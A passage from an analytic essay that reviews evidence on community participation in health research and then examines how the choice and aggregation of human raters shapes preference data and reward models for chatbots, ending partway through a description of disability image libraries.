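(The paper's abstract gives 0.41 for support.) People's behaviour changed more than their health did, plausibly because better habits take time to affect the body. But the behavioural gains may not have lasted. In the 20 trials that measured behaviour again later, the pooled effect was 0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.34.

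The last column shows how much of the difference between trials reflects real differences between programmes rather than chance in who took part. This share is very high in every row, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular programme. For health behaviour, the reported variation implies true effects between about −0.3 and 0.9 for most programmes. If these effects follow a bell curve, roughly one programme in seven did worse than what the researchers compared it with.

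O'Mara-Eves and colleagues tested many possible explanations for this variation, including the health topic, the participants' age and the quality of the trial, but few accounted for much of it.

### Deeper involvement or delivery by peers?

If affected people's knowledge is what makes these programmes work, programmes that give people more influence over the design should do better. O’Mara-Eves and colleagues grouped the trials of health behaviour by what the community did:

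| Role of the community | Trials | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the need itself | 17 | 0.31 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| Collaborated on the design | 16 | 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.51 |
| Gave its views on the design | 27 | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.38 |
| Delivered the programme | 38 | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| Other, including little involvement | 7 | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.42 |

Programmes delivered by community members had the largest average effect, and it made little difference whether the community had started a project, helped design it or only been consulted. The differences between the five groups could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The trials of delivery by community members were also smaller, averaging about 310 people against 850 to 1,900 in the three design groups, and probably involved more personal contact. When the team compared programmes by who delivered them, using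 peers or community members made almost no difference. Its advice that delivery by community members is "particularly effective" is therefore stronger than its results support.

Later reviews disagree about whether more participation brings better results. In *Community interventions with women's groups to improve women's and children's health* (2020), which covers studies in India, nine of the 12 studies in which communities were partners had positive effects, compared with two of the seven that only informed people. *Community-led strategies for communicable disease prevention and management* (2025), which reviews cluster-randomised trials in poorer countries, found no visible pattern between participation and results. Both reviews counted results only by direction, so a tiny benefit counted as much as a large one.

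In *Community-Based Participatory Intervention Research with American Indian Communities*, Hearod, Wetherill and colleagues (2019) tried to measure participation more finely. They scored 42 studies on 25 questions, such as whether the community helped to form the research question and who owned the data. They could not link higher scores to better health, but a link would have been hard to detect because only two of the studies were experiments, none reported a fall in disease, and most scored close to the maximum, with an average of 2.7 out of 3. The scores are more useful for showing where participation was limited. In 11 of the studies, they found no sign that the community had helped to form the research question, and in 15 they found no agreement about who owned the data.

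In *Impact of Participatory Health Research*, Oetzel, Wallerstein and colleagues (2018) used surveys to study how partnerships lead to results. They identified 294 federally funded CBPR projects in the United States. The lead investigators of 200 projects answered questions about money and control, and 450 investigators and partners rated how well they worked together and what they had achieved. The team tested a model in which good relationships help partners combine their strengths, which builds skills and lasting programmes that improve the community's health. The ratings fitted the model reasonably well.

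But the same people rated both the partnership and its results in the same survey, and somebody who enjoys working on a project may well rate everything about it highly. The survey also measured improvement in community health with a single question. The evidence for one link is more reliable because it comes partly from facts the investigators reported about who controlled their projects. Where a tribal government or health board had given final approval for a project, the community received a larger share of the money.

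*Community participation in health services development, implementation, and evaluation* (Haldane, Chuah and colleagues, 2019) concludes from 49 studies that community involvement improves health. Only 12 of those studies reported health outcomes, and only six were randomised trials. One of the six was a British trial with more than 10,000 adults, in which local partners helped plan and deliver activities to get people exercising. In the areas that received the programme, 16% of people said they had heard of it and 4% had taken part. The programme could hardly have changed people's health when so few knew about it, even if the partners knew their neighbours well.

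More recent reviews are mostly favourable. *The processes and impacts of co-designed health interventions* (2025) reports positive outcomes in 19 of 21 studies with Pacific peoples, though many of the studies had weak designs. In *A scoping review key elements and effects of cardiovascular disease management programs* (2023), all six randomised trials of CBPR programmes favoured the programme. *Reintroducing community health psychology* (2026) cites several new meta-analyses as evidence that CBPR can improve health and change behaviour. These reviews strengthen the case that participatory programmes often work, but a programme can work for reasons unrelated to participation.

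### Patients who help to recruit patients

Medical trials often fail to find enough participants, and patients may know why people like them decline to join. *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention* (Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues, 2018) pooled studies that compared recruitment with and without help from patients or other members of the public. In seven randomised studies, involvement raised the odds of enrolling by 16% (95% confidence interval 1% to 34%). If 100 out of 1,000 patients would normally join a trial, about 14 more would do so with involvement, though the true number could be from one to 30.

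Involvement multiplied the odds of enrolling by 3.14 when at least one of the people involved had lived experience of the condition, as a patient or a carer, compared with 1.07 when none of them did. Taken literally, with odds 3.14 times as high, enrolment would rise from 100 in 1,000 to about 260.

This is the most direct evidence in health research that lived-experience knowledge matters, but it is weak. It comes from all 19 studies that Crocker and colleagues could pool for enrolment, and they judged the 12 non-randomised ones to be at serious or critical risk of bias. They also looked at about ten other features of the studies, such as the number of people involved, and with that many comparisons there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one will look significant when none matters. They assumed there was no lived experience if a study did not mention it and its researchers did not reply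 to questions.

Church-based recruitment had opposite results in two of the non-randomised studies, depending on the circumstances. In a diabetes prevention trial among Mexican Americans, Catholic church partners, some of whom were themselves at high risk of diabetes, designed the recruitment and helped to run it. The odds of enrolling were 13 times as high as with the researchers' own methods. When churches tried to recruit African Americans who already had diabetes, the odds were less than half those of recruitment through the health system. The researchers suspected that people did not want their congregation to know they were ill. They might have learned this beforehand by asking a few church members with diabetes.

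None of the studies tested the effect of having patients help choose a trial's question or design the trial. There was too little evidence to tell whether involvement helps keep people in trials.

### Isolating the effect of participation

The main weakness of this literature is its choice of comparison groups. In 118 of the 131 trials that O'Mara-Eves and colleagues pooled, the two groups differed in more than participation. A typical programme might offer classes, advice and regular visits from a neighbour, while the comparison group gets usual care or nothing. If people in the programme eat better afterwards, the reason may be the classes rather than the community's participation.

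The problem affects even the trials with the most important outcomes. *Consumer engagement in health care policy, research and services* (Wiles, Kay and colleagues, 2022) combined four large trials from Nepal, Bangladesh and Vietnam and found that involving communities in care around birth reduced newborn deaths. In the Nepalese trial, the odds of a newborn dying were 30% lower. Saving lives is a good reason to run such programmes, but the comparison areas had no similar programme, so the trials cannot separate the value of what the women knew or decided from that of regular meetings about pregnancy and birth.

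The other 13 trials in the 2015 meta-analysis did isolate some form of participation, and their average effect was 0.34, against 0.33 for the rest. O'Mara-Eves and colleagues took this as reassurance that the weaker comparisons had not distorted their results. The match is surprising because participation alone should have a smaller effect than participation plus classes and visits, unless the classes and visits do nothing. With so few trials, it may well be a coincidence. The paper's examples also compare peers with professionals delivering the same material, which tests who delivers a programme, not whose knowledge went into it.

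A trial that isolated affected people's knowledge could work like this:

1. Recruit a few dozen clinics and randomly assign each to one of two kinds of planning panel. One kind has professionals only, and the other has professionals and patients.
2. Give every panel the same number of members, the same budget and the same meeting time. Extra professionals take the seats that patients have on the mixed panels.
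3. Have the same kind of staff deliver the resulting programmes, without telling them or the people they treat which kind of panel designed them.
4. Before the trial starts, let patients and professionals each choose some of the outcomes, and measure all of them in every clinic.
5. Follow people for several years, and treat the number of panels, as well as the number of patients, as the size of the trial.

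In a trial with 1,092 American veterans of the Gulf War, a focus group of veterans rewrote the information sheet for new participants. Wiles and colleagues report that the rewritten sheet made no difference to understanding, satisfaction or participation. The comparison was clean, but it tested the suggestions of only one focus group, however many veterans read the sheet. Another group might have made better suggestions.

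Wiles and colleagues excluded 64 studies because their designs could not separate the effect of involvement from other effects, leaving 23 randomised trials. One of these comes close to the ideal trial of how involvement affects the choice of goals. Six Canadian communities set priorities for chronic illness care, some with patients and some with professionals alone. According to Haldane and colleagues, professionals on their own put more weight on the technical quality of treatment. Where patients took part, agreement on common priorities rose by 41%, and the priorities were closer to two established models of good long-term care. Haldane and colleagues also report that involving patients cost 17% more and took 10% longer, although Wiles and colleagues list no difference in cost. The trial shows that patients can change what a health service aims for, but it did not measure whether anyone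 became healthier.

A much smaller trial, with 18 people, compared groups developing a clinical guideline with and without patient representatives. The groups proposed largely similar questions, benefits and harms, but only the one with patient representatives included being able to plan for the future.

Community Partners in Care comes closest to isolating the effect of joint planning on health outcomes, since all its programmes received the same toolkit. *Community Interventions to Promote Mental Health and Social Equity* (2019) notes that a Cochrane review called it the only high-quality study of what community planning adds. After six months, clients of the programmes that had planned together were doing better on several measures, including risk of homelessness. By 12 months, according to NNED's *Community Partners in Care* (2019), the effects on quality of life and psychiatric hospital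 stays were no longer consistent. Sherbourne and colleagues, who followed clients for up to three years, found signs of benefit among clients of both health and community organisations. But Barceló and colleagues found that after three years joint planning had made no significant difference to unmet needs for help with housing, work, money or legal problems.

The trial compared organisations that planned together with organisations that worked separately, which differs somewhat from comparing decisions made with and without depressed people. Community members had helped to develop the toolkit that both groups used, so the trial could not measure the value of that help. The programmes that planned together also had more meetings and support. *Study protocol for type II hybrid implementation-effectiveness trial* (2023) describes a trial in Vietnam that addresses the problem of this extra attention.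 It compares the usual way of introducing depression care with closer supervision and with a learning network that involves the community. If the network does better than supervision, extra attention will be a less likely explanation.

### What carries over to AI

The gain of 0.33 reflects the combined effect of the classes, the visits and everything else in the programmes, and it measures changes in people's habits, not the accuracy of a model. An AI developer should therefore not expect the same gain from involving affected people. The contributions that carry over are those participants can put into a form that a developer can use without them, such as a question, a measure or a better sentence.

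Better questions are the clearest example, and they can take a long time to emerge. *Building a Community-Academic Partnership* describes a researcher who visited a health organisation in rural Washington State about every six weeks. Its staff were wary because earlier university projects had brought their patients no lasting benefit. After a year they trusted him enough to ask his advice on another programme, and during that work they told him that many patients had untreated depression, which became the subject of a trial. A company that invites benefit claimants to a single workshop may hear only what they are willing to tell a stranger. But once it knows that claimants' main difficulty is, say, challenging a decision, it can build its chatbot around that problem.

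New measures carry over to AI systems just as well. The housing questions in Los Angeles kept producing information after the meetings that led to them had ended. "Being able to plan for the future" could similarly become part of the target variable for a system that recommends care, or a line in the rubric for a chatbot. Developers would still need to check that the measure captures what people meant by the phrase.

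Help with recruitment can improve an AI system indirectly by changing whose experience gets into the data. If refugees who had lost contact with an agency were more willing to answer a survey that other refugees had helped design, the developer would learn about placements missing from its records. It may also matter who asks the questions. Wiles and colleagues include two trials in which psychiatric patients answered questions about their care. In one, patients reported less satisfaction to fellow patients than to staff, and in the other they gave fellow patients more negative answers. The trials cannot show which answers were more honest, but people may well hesitate to criticise a service to its own staff.

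Affected people can also help to interpret results, as the community partners in Los Angeles did. Refugees in the Netherlands who moved away from the region where the government had placed them could explain why, which would help GeoMatch's developers decide how to treat their records. They would not need to do the statistics. The patients who advised Crocker and colleagues said they had only a limited grasp of the mathematics, but they helped to choose the review's question and decide which sources of bias to look for. In the heart-disease programmes reviewed in 2023, community partners rarely took part in analysis or interpretation, so developers who copied common practice in CBPR would miss much of this benefit.

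Oetzel and colleagues describe a cancer-screening project in San Francisco's Chinatown that produced some things an AI system could use and some it probably could not. Chinese-speaking researchers and community members spent many hours on a flip chart about bowel cancer. In it, they praised people for looking after their health and recommended combining Chinese and Western approaches, instead of telling them that traditional remedies do not work. A chatbot could learn to answer the same way from the chart itself or from raters who preferred such answers.

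Many recent immigrants distrusted research and suspected that the government wanted something from them. NICOS, a respected local health coalition, hired the lay health workers who delivered the programme, and its reputation helped people trust the researchers. The trial increased both knowledge and screening. A chatbot trained on everything those workers said would lack their standing in Chinatown, and it could not honestly tell a nervous patient that it had been through the test itself.

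Announcing that affected people helped to build a system may not earn much trust. *The impact of advertising patient and public involvement on trial recruitment* (Hughes-Morley, Hann and colleagues, 2016) tested whether patients were more likely to join a mental health trial if the researchers told them about the patients involved in running it. Among 8,182 people, telling them made no difference to enrolment.

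Software may still keep some benefits of peer delivery. If a neighbour's advice works mainly because she explains things clearly and knows which worries to address, a model could learn much of that from her. But training on her words will not be enough if the advice works because people trust her, or because she will ask next week whether they made the appointment. A developer could test this by comparing the effects of the same advice from a peer, a chatbot trained on peers' conversations, and an ordinary chatbot.

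## Experiments on how the choice of raters changes preference data

A developer who wants a chatbot to learn from people's judgments has to decide whose judgments to collect and how to combine them. Experiments and simple arithmetic show how much each choice matters.

### How a reward model combines its raters

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score, s, and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

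P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

When two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95%. In training, the developer adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the Bradley-Terry model assumes that each rater perceives the true value of an answer plus a personal bias, and that everyone's bias comes from the same random distribution. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the model also treats all evaluators equally. These assumptions are reasonable when raters judge the same thing with varying care. But if one group knows something the others don't, the model treats that knowledge as random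 error.

For the benefit claimant whose working hours have gone up, answer A says to report the change, and answer B adds that she should keep dated proof. Suppose people who have never claimed a benefit choose A 60% of the time because it is shorter, and claimants choose it only 5% of the time. If people who have never claimed supply 90% of the labels, A wins 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 54.5% of the comparisons. Its score is then ln(0.545 / 0.455) = 0.18 higher than B's.

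| Claimants' share of the labels | Comparisons that A wins | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| 18% | about 50% | about 0 |
| 30% | 43.5% | −0.26 |
| 50% | 32.5% | −0.73 |
| 100% | 5.0% | −2.94 |

B wins only if claimants supply more than about 18% of the labels. Their near-unanimity hardly lowers this threshold, which would still be about 17% if they all chose B every time.

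Later steps can widen A's lead. If the developer asks three people drawn from the same pool about each pair and keeps only the majority's choice, A wins 57% of the time instead of 54.5%. In the standard formula for reinforcement learning, the trained model's odds of writing A instead of B are its original odds multiplied by e^(score difference / penalty weight). The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. With even odds at the start and a penalty weight of 0.1, a score difference of 0.18 makes the model write A about 86% of the time. Claimants would then usually get the answer they rejected in 95% of their own choices.

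When raters compare more than two answers, pooling their preferences does not always favour the majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a reward model trained on raters with hidden differences ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer a point for every comparison it wins. Suppose six raters rank three answers in the order A, C, B, and four rank them C, B, A. If everyone compares every pair, C wins 14 comparisons, A wins 12 and B wins 4, so C comes first even though six of the ten raters prefer A to C.

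*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as a preference for compromise, since Borda count gives lower scores to answers that divide people. Compromise can protect a minority with a strong objection, but only if one of the answers is a compromise. Without B in the comparisons, A would beat C by six to four, so the claimants' influence depends partly on which answers the model happened to write.

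The developer should at least be able to infer from the small score difference of 0.18 that raters were divided, but real reward models often lose this information. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that reward models gave similar score differences to disputed pairs and to pairs on which raters agreed, even after training on every rater's label.

### Who supplies the judgments

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT using about 40 contractors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe today's raters as paid annotators in managed production systems, whom developers often reach through crowdwork platforms or contractors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 fits that description. The company says it believes in fair pay for its crowdworkers and that its procurement contracts set standards for their wellness, wherever they work. This suggests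 that suppliers do at least some of the hiring, so they also influence who the raters are.

For technical subjects, developers turn to specialists. Anthropic's card describes panels of experts in virology and in chemical and biological defence, who tested the model and rated its help on a written scale. These panels were evaluating the model, but the same reasoning applies to training labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists expert labels as one remedy when raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one. In mental health care, clinicians annotated the dataset in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025). All these experts qualify through their training, so a patient who has taken a drug for ten years would probably have to join as an ordinary crowdworker, if at all.

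*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers and practitioners now widely use language models as judges, including to label data and check safety, because the models are cheap and easy to scale and often agree with human raters. It also cites a growing number of studies that question how valid and reliable these judgments are.

Outsiders usually struggle to find out who a company's raters were. According to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographic information. PRISM, a dataset from 2024 with participants from 75 countries, is an exception. *PLURAL* (2026) notes that more than 65% of PRISM's participants were white and over 40% came from the United States or Britain.

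### Local experts and students in Chicago

In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (2019), Patton, Blandfort and colleagues made an early comparison of raters with and without local experience. They hired two raters through a violence prevention organisation in Chicago: a man in his early twenties from the community and a woman in her late twenties who was an outreach worker. They also trained two social work graduate students. All four labelled 1,851 tweets with pictures for signs of aggression, loss and substance use. The tweets came from the online network of a teenage gang member who had died in 2014.

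The students labelled 2.9% and 4.8% of the tweets as aggressive, while the local experts labelled 13.4% and 20.3% as aggressive. In about 95% of the cases where the two groups disagreed about aggression, the local experts had labelled the tweet aggressive and the students had not.

Interviews showed some of what the students had missed. The local experts could distinguish "throwing up" a gang's hand sign, which shows allegiance, from "throwing down" the sign, which is an insult. They recognised a handmade card as the kind people send from prison, and the faces in a drawing as local rappers who had been killed. A hand gesture in the picture did not make the students significantly more likely to label a tweet as aggressive. Hiring more students would therefore probably not have exposed the gap.

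The groups differed in more than knowledge. Patton and colleagues suggest that the local experts may have leaned towards "aggressive" because a missed threat could lead to the death of somebody they knew, while the students may have been wary of reinforcing stereotypes about Black teenagers. The students had also completed a five-step training, whereas the researchers deliberately let the local experts define aggression for themselves. Each label therefore reflected a rater's judgement of what a gesture meant, how bad a missed threat would be and what counted as aggression.

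The two groups disagreed strongly about aggression, but their labels for loss and substance use correlated at 0.84 and 0.78. Later accounts imply broader disagreement, as when Chehbouni and colleagues cite the study as showing strong disagreement. The local experts disagreed with each other about aggression on 13% of the tweets, and on about 29% of those that showed a hand gesture. They also admitted that they sometimes clicked the wrong label.

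With only two people on each side, the study cannot separate the effect of local experience from individual differences. Both local experts and one of the students were African American, yet both students found little aggression. This fits the view that knowing the neighbourhood mattered more than race, though one student is very little evidence. The labels were never checked against later violence, so nobody knows whose labels predicted it better.

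### Who recognises distress?

Research in the early 2020s, much of it on hate speech, showed that raters' identities and beliefs affect their labels. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) studied the same question in mental health, where datasets usually treat raters as one group and record a single verdict. Their study is much larger than the one in Chicago, and they registered their hypotheses in advance.

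They collected posts from six Reddit forums: one each for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. The procedure was as follows:

1. They selected about 200 posts per forum. Most came from searches for language about distress, and 40 were a random sample from the forum.
2. They recruited 321 American adults through the platform Prolific and paid them $10 an hour to label 30 posts each.
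3. In-group raters shared the forum's identity, so fathers rated posts from the fathers' forum. They knew which forum the posts came from, and those who did not already use it were asked to browse it for five to ten minutes.
4. Out-group raters saw only the text of each post.
5. Raters judged whether the author was in no distress, mild distress, or moderate or worse distress, and whether the author was looking for support. Each post was meant to get four raters of each kind.

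The two groups found distress about equally often, in 77.2% and 77.1% of their judgments. Aquilina and colleagues then combined the in-group ratings of each post into a community label and measured how often individual raters matched it. In-group raters matched it 82.3% of the time and out-group raters 80.5%. After adjusting for differences between posts and between raters, the odds of a match were 1.18 times as high for in-group raters (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.39). There was no difference between the groups on whether the posts' authors wanted support.

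An in-group rater matched the community's label on roughly two more posts in every hundred. If in-group raters cost much more, a developer might reasonably decide that this improvement is not worth the price.

The results varied between groups. In the full sample, the odds ratio was 1.61 for mothers, 1.57 for fathers, 1.40 for non-binary people and 0.91 for veterans, but none of these results remained significant after correction for testing six groups. Among the randomly sampled posts, the overall ratio was 1.32, and the clearest result was for non-binary people, at 2.96 (1.66 to 5.29). Aquilina and colleagues sensibly conclude that the benefit varies between communities, without attributing it to any one of them.

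The random posts are more informative about ordinary use, because the searches had favoured posts with obvious distress. Among these posts, out-group raters thought 86% of those by veterans were asking for support, while veterans thought 63% were. The difference narrowly missed significance after correction. If it is real, a chatbot trained on out-group ratings would offer support to many veterans who had not asked for it.

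The odds ratio cannot separate the effect of identity from the effect of context, because the in-group raters had the right identity and also knew where the posts came from. People who already used the forum did about as well as people who had just browsed it (82.6% against 82.1%), which suggests that a few minutes of context may explain much of the in-group advantage. Giving out-group raters the same information would have tested this.

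The study also scored raters against the community's own labels. Nobody asked the people who wrote the posts how they had felt, so the scores show how well a rater reproduces the community's reading of a post. That is the right measure of a community's views, but a developer who wants to know which writers were in danger would need to find out what happened to them.

The study also tested AI judges. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all models from 2025, scored between 0.57 and 0.62 against the communities' labels, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each level of distress equal weight. The typical in-group rater scored 0.57. But the AI systems' errors often went mostly in one direction. Olmo-3, a small open model, overestimated distress in 42% of posts and underestimated it in 4%, while Claude Opus 4 overestimated it in 10% and underestimated it in 34%. The combined out-group ratings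 were too high for 18% of posts and too low for 19%. Errors in both directions partly cancel out when a developer trains on many labels, but if a single AI judge labels everything, its bias affects all of the data.

### Offensive posts, and what a model learns from them

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 Americans judge how toxic 6,822 posts would be to the group each post was about. The eight groups included Black, Jewish, Muslim and Asian people, and each post was rated by about three members of the group and three outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed about whether a post was toxic in 27.5% of cases.

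Two panels of three raters would disagree quite often even if they came from the same community. If each rater has a 75% chance of giving the more common label, the panels' majority labels differ on about 26% of posts. Agreement within the study was only moderate, so chance probably accounts for much of the 27.5% disagreement.

The direction of the disagreements varied by group in a way that chance would not explain. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated posts about Asians as less toxic. Adding in-group raters could therefore make a moderation system more lenient on posts about some groups and stricter on posts about others. Outsiders who want to protect a group may cause its members' own conversations to be removed.

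*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) also links community membership to differences in how people label emotions in African American English. But *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, argues that comparing insiders with outsiders treats all insiders as if they thought alike.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of raters changes the models trained on their ratings. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI answers to prompts about gender, then trained separate versions of seven small and medium-sized models on different groups' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the emotional awareness score by 0.049, and training on white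 participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046.

The choice of raters had small effects on the finished models. These effects don't show that some groups give better feedback, because GPT-4o-mini scored the models. If a group judged emotional awareness by different standards from those reflected in GPT-4o-mini's scores, the model trained on that group's feedback would score lower, however good the feedback was.

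The way Ali and colleagues combined the ratings made a bigger difference. Compared with no training, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings of each answer reduced it by 0.229, and taking the majority rating reduced it by 0.158. Using only answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by just 0.039. The amount of data may explain part of these differences, because keeping every rating yields about three times as many training examples as taking one label per answer. But averaging also leaves one label per answer, and it worked nearly as well. Majority voting apparently discarded useful information, perhaps about how strongly the minority felt.

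### Ratings without a preference behind them

All these experiments assume that a rating shows what the rater thinks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it often doesn't. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

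One proposal is to check each rater's consistency in four ways: whether they give the same answer when an item is repeated, when its wording changes, and when its options are reordered, and whether they take similar positions on different items that involve the same value. A rater who fails a check may have no view, may be making one up each time, or may have misunderstood the task.

Existing datasets allow only some of these checks. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Rating a reply to a greeting seems unlikely to express any of the rater's values, so developers should probably not ask for such ratings.

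They looked more closely at 44 PRISM cases with identical prompts and replies, and classed 57% as showing no real attitude and 32% as preferences made up on the spot. These percentages cover only ratings that had already failed the check, so they do not mean that 57% of all preference data shows no real attitude.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied changes of wording using PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing, 17% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in more technical language. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a preference that depends on wording. It could equally be a lack of knowledge, since a person who firmly opposes sabotaging reactors may not recognise sabotage when it is described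 in technical terms. A nuclear engineer would probably have given both prompts the same score.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

That is a large effect for a cleaning step that many developers would consider routine, but two things may inflate it. Removing raters at random would also flip some close votes. The scale also stops at 100, so raters who score nearly everything between 90 and 100 have less room to be inconsistent than those who use the middle of the scale, which may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

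These findings complicate the call for more diverse raters. If a developer recruits from ten more countries, some of the added disagreement may come from different values and some from people answering at random, and the two look the same in a table of votes. Claimants may also lack firm views. In the example of dated proof, suppose that 30% of the claimants' labels were coin tosses. Claimants would then choose A 18.5% of the time instead of 5%, and would need to supply 24% of the labels instead of 18% for B to win.

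In PluriHarms, raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of their inconsistency. A filter for consistency is therefore unlikely to remove many more people from one group than from another, but a developer could not choose consistent raters in advance and would have to repeat some questions to find out which answers are stable. The developer should also check whom the filter removes, because a claimant who gives different answers about reporting a partner's income may be remembering two occasions when honesty had different results.

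Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that a rater's state may matter. Someone who has spent the morning labelling distressing material might prefer warmer, more reassuring answers in the afternoon. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences would shift in the same direction, and collecting more labels would not average out the effect. They offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers. It would be especially worth testing on affected people, since rating fifty answers about a stopped payment could be hard on someone whose own payment has stopped.

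### Small differences between groups

A common reply to calls for more representative raters is that people differ far more within groups than between them, and the evidence largely supports this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed three datasets in which many people had judged the same texts, in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. No single characteristic, such as age or country, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in judgments of a text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

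*Beyond Demographics* (2025) finds that a rater's earlier ratings predict new ones better than demographic details do, and that adding those details does not improve a model that already has information about the individual rater. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), the content of a tweet mattered far more than who was labelling it. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), however, reports that combinations of characteristics explain a substantial part of the variation, whereas an earlier study that examined them one at a time found no effect.

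However, a difference between groups that barely helps predict an individual's choice can still determine which answer a reward model scores higher. If one group chooses A over B 55% of the time and another group of equal size does so 45% of the time, group membership accounts for only 1% of the variation in their choices. Yet a reward model trained on the first group's choices would score A higher, while one trained on the second group's would score B higher.

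Wang and colleagues make the same point mathematically. If individual quirks are independent and have variance σ², they add σ²/n to the squared error of an average over n people, so their effect shrinks as n grows, while a difference between groups remains. In their experiments, telling a language model about each rater's background hardly improved its predictions of individual judgments, but for models without extra training it cut the squared error in predicting the average judgment by about a third. Part of that gain may be mechanical, because a model given only the text has less input that could make its yes-or-no answers vary, which makes their average more extreme.

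By the same arithmetic, with two equal groups, 6.2% of the variation corresponds to one group choosing A about 62% of the time and the other 38%. The example of dated proof assumes a far wider gap, 60% against 5%. Demographic groups rarely differ that much over whether a post is offensive. People who have been through a particular situation might well differ that much from people who haven't, on something learned only through experience, like the hand signs in Chicago. But none of the larger experiments recruited raters by what they had been through. They recruited fathers, women or Muslims, and asked about tone, offence and distress.

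### Expertise, instructions and right answers

Another reply is that developers would gain more from clearer questions than from different raters. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each rater could answer consistently, so repeating the questions would not reveal the ambiguity. Claimants and outsiders may disagree only because they read the word differently, so the developer should rewrite the question before concluding that their values differ.

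Coyne shows that the wording of a question can change the rater's task. "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks raters to predict other people's views, while "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" asks them to make a decision. Suvarna and colleagues asked all their raters whether a post would be toxic to the group it mentioned, so raters outside that group had to guess how its members would react. A different question might have produced more or less disagreement.

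The chatbot's developer could replace "Which answer is better?" with "Which answer would leave this person better protected if the office lost her form?" Many people who have never claimed a benefit would then choose B. But writing that question requires knowing that offices lose forms, so claimants might contribute more by helping with the instructions than by supplying a tenth of the votes.

Professional training matters most where answers can be wrong. In one Anthropic exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists used an unreleased version of its model to plan a defence against a crop disease. Specialists in plant disease noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged. But their lead was small. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. In Anthropic's wider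 testing, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

A benefit claimant who asks whether she must report a change in her hours also needs a correct answer. The law determines that answer, and an experienced welfare adviser is more likely to know it than a random claimant. If most claimants believed that they did not have to report a small increase, a reward model trained on their preferences could cost other claimants money.

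The value of dated proof is also partly a factual question. A developer could count the appeal decisions in which people lost because they could not show that they had reported a change. If that happens regularly, B is the better answer, and the developer should not leave the matter to a vote of either group. Appeal records would still miss claimants who gave up before appealing, and welfare advisers might never have met them.

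## Ways to put community knowledge into training data and reward models

Affected people can shape a model by rating its answers, creating training examples, or choosing the written principles that guide training. Developers can also infer these people's standards from what they already write online, or give each group its own scores in the reward model. Engineers have built working versions of all these methods.

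### Image libraries made by disability organisations

Image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions, often depict disabled people badly. Microsoft's *Why better AI starts with the people it often misses* mentions amputees with extra limbs and blind people wearing blindfolds. Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, describe a tool called the Community Library Creator, which Microsoft researchers developed over three months with three organisations. One represents people with vision impairments in Kenya, another people of short stature in Kenya, and the third people with dwarfism in the United States. Each organisation appointed a project lead, and the work went as follows:

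1. The lead chose about ten pictures that represented the members well and explained each choice.
2. The lead arranged the main themes as a magazine, with a cover and feature pages, to think about how outsiders would see the members.
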